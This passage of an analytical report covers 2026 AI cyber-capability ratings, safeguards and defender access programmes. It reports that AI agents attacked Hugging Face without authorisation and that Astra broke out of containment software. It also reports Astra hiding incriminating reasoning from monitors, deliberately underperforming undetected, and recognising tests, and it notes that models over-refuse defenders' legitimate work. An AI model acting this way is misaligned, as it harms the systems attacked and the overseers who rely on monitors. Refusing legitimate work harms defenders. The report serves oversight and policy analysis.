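| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% of tests | 6.3% of runs |
| Astra | None | 29.2% of runs, with a pre-release version |

Both results can be true, partly because they measure different things. The share of completed attacks depends on how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. To use invented numbers, if GPT-5.6 Sol tried in half of AISI's runs and succeeded in one attempt out of eight, it would complete the attack in about 6% of runs. If Astra tried in a third of the runs and succeeded nine times out of ten, it would complete the attack in 30%. In this example, Astra tries less often but completes more attacks because it is better at hacking.

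That can't be the whole explanation, because Astra must have tried in at least 29.2% of AISI's runs, compared with none of OpenAI's. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI based the decoy test on the Hugging Face attack and, after that attack, put particular effort into training Astra to respect safety restrictions. Astra may therefore have learned to avoid that kind of violation but not others. The pre-release version that AISI tested may also have differed from the one OpenAI tested, or Astra may have recognised the decoys as a test.

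Even without AISI's result, a score of zero would not prove that Astra never does this. If OpenAI ran 100 tests and saw no attempts, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

OpenAI also tested how Astra responds when an automated reviewer rejects one of its actions. Astra could stop, look for a safer alternative, retry nearly the same action, or exploit a weakness in the setup to get around the reviewer. It never tried to get around the reviewer. This is further evidence that Astra respects explicit refusals, but a model could attack many systems without receiving one.

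### How often it happens

The attack on Hugging Face shows that current models can break into a real company without anyone telling them to, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Siddik notes that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account gives a rate.

In OpenAI's test, the rate of attack depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, the 700 that attacked made up 3.5%. Among agents that were on the message board during the attack, the share was over 90%. Most of the others may have had a task they could solve, or may never have found the board. In another set of 122 runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs (8%).

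Users don't normally give a model impossible hacking tasks with its safeguards off. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the instructions and harness from its public products could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. If a 100-fold reduction applied to GPT-5.6 Sol's 56% rate in the decoy test, the model would still attempt an attack in about one in 180 of those tasks. The rate on everyday work is probably much lower, but customers give these models far more tasks than OpenAI ran in its test.

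The number of known incidents is also a minimum, because someone has to notice an attack and trace it to a model. Hugging Face noticed this attack within days but could not identify the model until OpenAI found the stolen credentials.

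## What reaching a threshold set in motion

OpenAI was still repairing the systems its agents had broken out of when it tested its next model, Astra. On 6 August 2026, less than four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two cyber thresholds. It announced this the next day. The table shows how OpenAI rated its models in 2026 and what it did as a result.

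| Date | Model | Rating | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | Added automated monitoring and started an access programme for defenders |
| 7 August | Astra | Critical not ruled out | Tightened security and paused work on the model that fell short of it |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6 Cyber | High | Gave access only to approved defenders |
| 1 September | Astra | Critical | Released the model two days later with new safeguards |
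| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | High | Released them with the safeguards of the GPT-5.6 models |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Gave access to selected approved defenders |

The February safeguards were fairly simple. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) to look for suspicious activity. It also began to check the identity of people who wanted the model for riskier security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company added these checks because a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a developer or an attacker.

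GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper relatives of Astra. OpenAI rated them High, so it gave them an older set of safeguards than Astra's. Judging that a model falls just short of Critical therefore affects how closely OpenAI monitors it.

### The tests behind the Critical rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report published with the model, describes the tests that contributed most to the rating. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and working copies of a widely used program, and standard research tools such as debuggers. Astra had web access and could direct up to 64 helper agents. The experts could stop unsafe behaviour and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research, so the tests were closer to the threshold's condition, "without human intervention", than the label "expert-led" implies.

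One target was a hardened browser. After 29 hours, Astra had combined several previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the released version. At their request, Astra adapted the attack to the released version, which took another 12 hours. The experts helped by noticing the problem and telling Astra to continue, but an attacker would also notice if an exploit failed on the real product.

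The other target was the kernel of a hardened operating system. Astra went from an account with few privileges to root access within 12 hours. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra had combined several flaws, but according to the system card, it found several and needed only one. The result is equally serious for the machine's owner either way, but an exploit that needs one flaw is usually easier to build than one that needs a chain.

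Irregular's outside tests support a more cautious assessment of Astra. It succeeded against some browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "hardened" or given Astra less time. Either way, its results make it harder to argue that Astra can defeat "many" hardened systems, as the threshold requires.

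OpenAI also tested whether its models could break through the kind of software that helps contain its own agents. Astra broke through 10 of 22 such programs, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. OpenAI has further barriers behind these programs, so the test does not show that Astra could have escaped. The result is still a reason why a laboratory has to reconsider its own defences when its models improve. According to Help Net Security, in later tests of OpenAI's own systems, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models broke out of isolated virtual machines and ran code on the host computers. OpenAI used the findings to patch software and tighten its network restrictions.

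No test score determined the rating. For each biology test, the system card gives the score that would suggest a dangerous level of skill, such as 31% on one set of virology questions, which is based on how human experts did. It gives no such scores for the cyber tests. OpenAI had also retired the two tests it used to recognise High, a set of hacking puzzles and a benchmark of known flaws, because models had become too good at them. Outsiders can read the evidence for Critical but can't check it against a standard OpenAI published beforehand.

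### What OpenAI paused

On 7 August, OpenAI announced it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on the networks and tools the model could reach, and encrypted weights. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and alert people who can stop the work. Before staff could use Astra widely for coding, it had to pass tests of whether it stayed within limits and then go through a period of restricted use.

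The two-week training pause had a different cause. OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, to strengthen its systems after the attack on Hugging Face. It then held back larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, while it set stricter requirements for the training environment. These runs were for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted a large one on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had reached Critical, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

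OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company never announced a complete halt, and it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. By the time it confirmed the rating, it considered its safeguards good enough for release. This fits the wording of the rule, but the warning of 7 August changed more than the confirmation did, and the halt requirement seems to have had little effect of its own.

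The release came only 27 days after the warning. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release during this time, but it has not published its original planned release date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

In late September OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models again, this time after a series of incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions. It resumed in October with stronger protection and no internet access for the models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. Both general training pauses therefore followed model behavior, while reaching the threshold led to restrictions on one model.

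### The safeguards on Astra

OpenAI planned its protections against misuse around three scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack on industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. An attacker could split the work for any of these into requests that look harmless individually and spread them over several accounts. A filter that checks each answer separately would miss this, so OpenAI also looks at how each account is used over time.

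| Safeguard | How it works | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Astra learns to decline forbidden requests, including disguised ones | Some disguised requests still succeed |
| Activation classifiers | Programs watch the model's internal activity and pause its answer if it may be turning harmful, while another check decides whether to block it | OpenAI uses them only for higher-risk uses |
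| Misuse monitor | A fast classifier picks out messages about cyber or biology, and a slower model decides which answers to block | It sometimes blocks legitimate work |
| Account limits | Suspicious patterns lead to closer review, stricter refusals, suspension or a ban | Defenders' work can produce the same patterns |
| Misalignment monitor | A system reads the model's reasoning and actions for steps nobody authorised, and can stop the task | It runs alongside the work, so harm can occur before it reacts |

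The misalignment monitor was new for outside customers. It addresses unauthorised actions by the model, whereas the other four mainly address misuse. OpenAI can't apply all of its functions everywhere, because some programs send each request separately, with nothing to connect it to the one before. The monitor can check these requests and raise an alert, but it can't reconstruct the whole task or pause it automatically.

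### What a refusal rate of 91.5% means

To measure refusals, OpenAI had attacking models write prompts designed to get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals don't overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

The comparison puts GPT-5.6 Sol at some disadvantage, because the attackers had practised on models of its generation. Astra could also have learned to recognise the style of particular attackers. To limit this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data. The improvement is probably real, but it may be smaller against methods that people invent after seeing Astra.

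About one prompt in twelve (8.5%) still got through, and an attacker who can try again has better odds. If attempts were independent, an attacker making ten of them would succeed at least once 59% of the time, and over 99% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are only illustrations, because a model that resists one version of a prompt may also resist similar ones. Astra also did better than earlier models in a separate OpenAI test, in which attackers adapt over several messages and a single unsafe answer counts as a failure for the model.

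The test also left out every safeguard except the model's own refusals. In the public product, a prompt that gets past the model still has to get past the classifiers and account checks. The 8.5% therefore overestimates how often an ordinary user's attempt would succeed. But the layers may share weaknesses, so it would be wrong to multiply their failure rates as if they were unrelated.

Cyber was Astra's weakest category in this test. Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts about biology and violence. The prompts may differ in difficulty, so this does not prove that its cyber refusals are weaker, but cyber is also the only category OpenAI rates Critical for Astra.

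Attacks on the complete system were less successful. Four private companies searched for jailbreaks, with more information than ordinary users get about why the system blocked their attempts. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require it to unlock forbidden help without making the model much worse at hacking. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has since addressed them. Part of that search used about 200,000 hours of GPU time. The search also had access to the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules, so finding the same weaknesses from outside would probably take more effort.

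Government testers have had more success bypassing the safeguards of other models. Digital Watch reports that when AISI tested GPT-5.5 earlier in the year, its experts found one method that produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's summary of AISI's 2025 trends report, says that safeguards were improving but that testers could still bypass them in every system they examined. Astra's safeguards are newer, and nobody has shown that such a method works against them. Still, given this record, a search by four companies that OpenAI selected offers limited reassurance.

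### A model that can hide its reasoning

The misalignment monitor relies partly on reading the model's chain of thought, which has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

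OpenAI tested its monitoring by instructing Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that saw only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack when Astra did not know about the monitor. It caught far fewer when OpenAI told Astra about it, even though nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every successful attack. OpenAI's monitors for customers read both reasoning and actions, which makes this weakness less serious, but they may still miss harmful actions that look more innocent than an attack on a decoy.

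Hidden reasoning could also affect the ratings, because capability tests depend on the model trying. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor of its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. Astra's very high cyber scores give no sign that it held back on those tests, but a later model that did could receive a lower rating, and weaker safeguards, than it should.

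Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In simulated coding work based on OpenAI's internal tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned in 8.8% of cases that it might be in a test, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Insider reports that OpenAI was still worried about this when it released GPT-6 Cyber. That model almost always stayed within its permitted scope in testing, but PCQuest cautions that it may not behave the same way in every real environment.

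### How Anthropic withheld a model without a threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

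The next month, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. It planned a general release once it had developed "far stronger safeguards", and it later released models of this class with added protections. When it explained the delay, Anthropic cited no rule requiring it, and its safety policy has no cyber threshold, so the decision seems to have been voluntary.

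Anthropic kept its model from the public without having a cyber threshold, while OpenAI had one and released a Critical model two days after confirming the rating. This seems to count against the idea that a threshold makes a company more cautious. However, the two decisions were five months apart, and OpenAI used that time to develop protections that neither company had in April. OpenAI also made Astra refuse most advanced security work, whereas Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview to do that work.

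Anthropic's freedom to decide could have had the opposite result. If a competitor had released a similar model in May, Anthropic's policy would not have required it to keep holding back Mythos Preview. The company also never said what test the safeguards had to pass, so outsiders could not judge whether it released the later models too early or too late. OpenAI's rule is only slightly better in this respect, since the company has not said, for example, what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

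### Access for defenders

Both companies give approved defenders more than they give the public. Some programmes offer a better model, and others offer the same model with fewer restrictions:

| Programme | Who can join | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, Anthropic | Organisations responsible for critical software | Mythos Preview, before the public had a comparable model |
| Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic | Security professionals with legitimate work | Anthropic's public models without some of the cyber safeguards |
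| Daybreak Blue, OpenAI | Approved individuals and organisations | General models with safeguards adapted to defensive work |
| Daybreak Red, OpenAI | Approved teams that do advanced research or authorised attacks | Models trained specially for security work |

Daybreak grew out of the Trusted Access programme that OpenAI started in February. Applicants have to verify their identity, accept monitoring and make a legally binding promise to follow the rules. Since September, individual members have also had to protect their accounts with a physical security key.

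These conditions matter because a member's account is valuable to attackers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95% of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. An attacker who stole a Red account would therefore avoid most of the refusals, leaving monitoring as the only safeguard. According to The Vanguard USA, thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and OpenAI's added measures for GPT-6 Cyber include stricter identity checks and more frequent reports to the company when a request involves high-risk work.

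Daybreak Blue lies between the public service and Red. The table shows how often two general models completed different kinds of task, with and without Daybreak Blue.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a proof that a flaw is exploitable | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Test a system by attacking it with permission | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
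| Advanced requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | Not given | 3.5% |

With Blue, both models also completed every task that involved finding, analysing or patching flaws. Blue therefore seems to suit a team that reviews and repairs its own code, but it is far less useful for testing whether several flaws can be combined into a complete attack. Without Blue, a user can rarely get Astra to prove a flaw, although maintainers rely on such proofs to tell real reports from invented ones.

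### Defenders who are refused

Many defenders have complained that the leading models refuse too much, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Even security researchers with approved access to GPT-5.5 Cyber told OpenAI that it kept refusing legitimate work. It completed 57.3% of the advanced requests. Others say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

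Hugging Face's experience in July supports the complaint, because commercial models refused to analyse the records of the attack. An organisation that applies only after a break-in may have to wait for approval when it needs access most.

OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. Before Astra's release, it warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, defended the safeguards in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. He expects these capabilities to help defenders fix serious weaknesses, but says that without safeguards they could also make attackers more effective. OpenAI has also responded by widening access. It trained GPT-5.6 Cyber to refuse less, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised use over six months to groups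 such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

Subsidies help a small organisation that can't afford the model, but not one that fails the identity check or needs a task that its tier excludes. Defenders who are refused access can turn to open-weight models, as Hugging Face did, though they lose some quality and time. Attackers can use open-weight models too, so a restriction keeps a skill from them only until those models catch up, which by most estimates takes months.

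Nobody has measured how many flaws stayed open because a model refused to help a defender. OpenAI quotes the technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company, who says GPT-5.6 Cyber took less than a day to complete work that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks. OpenAI chose this example, and the gain came partly from the model's greater skill as well as from fewer refusals. If such gains are common, however, refusals considerably slow the teams that receive them.

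### Whether the thresholds worked as designed

OpenAI tightened security around Astra one day after concluding that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it had new safeguards in place before release. Waiting for certainty would have left the model less protected for another three and a half weeks. Because of the Critical rating, outsiders also got a detailed account of the tests and of weaknesses in several safeguards.

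The thresholds did less to address the danger already seen in the attack on Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI rated High, and an unreleased model. At High, the framework requires safeguards against a model's own actions before wide use inside the company, but these agents were in a test with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI later concluded that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. If so, the weak point was the testing, which a rule tied to release or wide internal use does not cover. The controls of August 2026 do cover training and tests of Astra, and OpenAI introduced the first of them because of the attack.

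OpenAI judged its own work throughout. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal report, and the public has seen only a summary of that report. The decision to release Astra was not necessarily wrong, but the cautious reading of the evidence behind the rating is easier to verify than the judgement about the safeguards.

Outside checks were useful but incomplete. AISI had limited time to examine Astra before release and could not finish testing how well monitors work when the model acts as an agent. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This finding could have informed the release decision if it had come a month earlier, but neither AISI nor any other outside tester could have required OpenAI to wait.

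It is also unclear whether the safeguards have reduced attacks. Refusal and completion rates measure how models respond to test prompts, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a measured effect on real misuse. Even a fall in malicious requests to their services would be hard to interpret, because attackers might have switched to open-weight models. When investigators recover an attacker's tools, as Google did with exploit_agent, they can sometimes tell which model the attacker used and how the attacker got access. Enough such cases would show whether attackers are giving up, switching to other services or models, or using stolen accounts.
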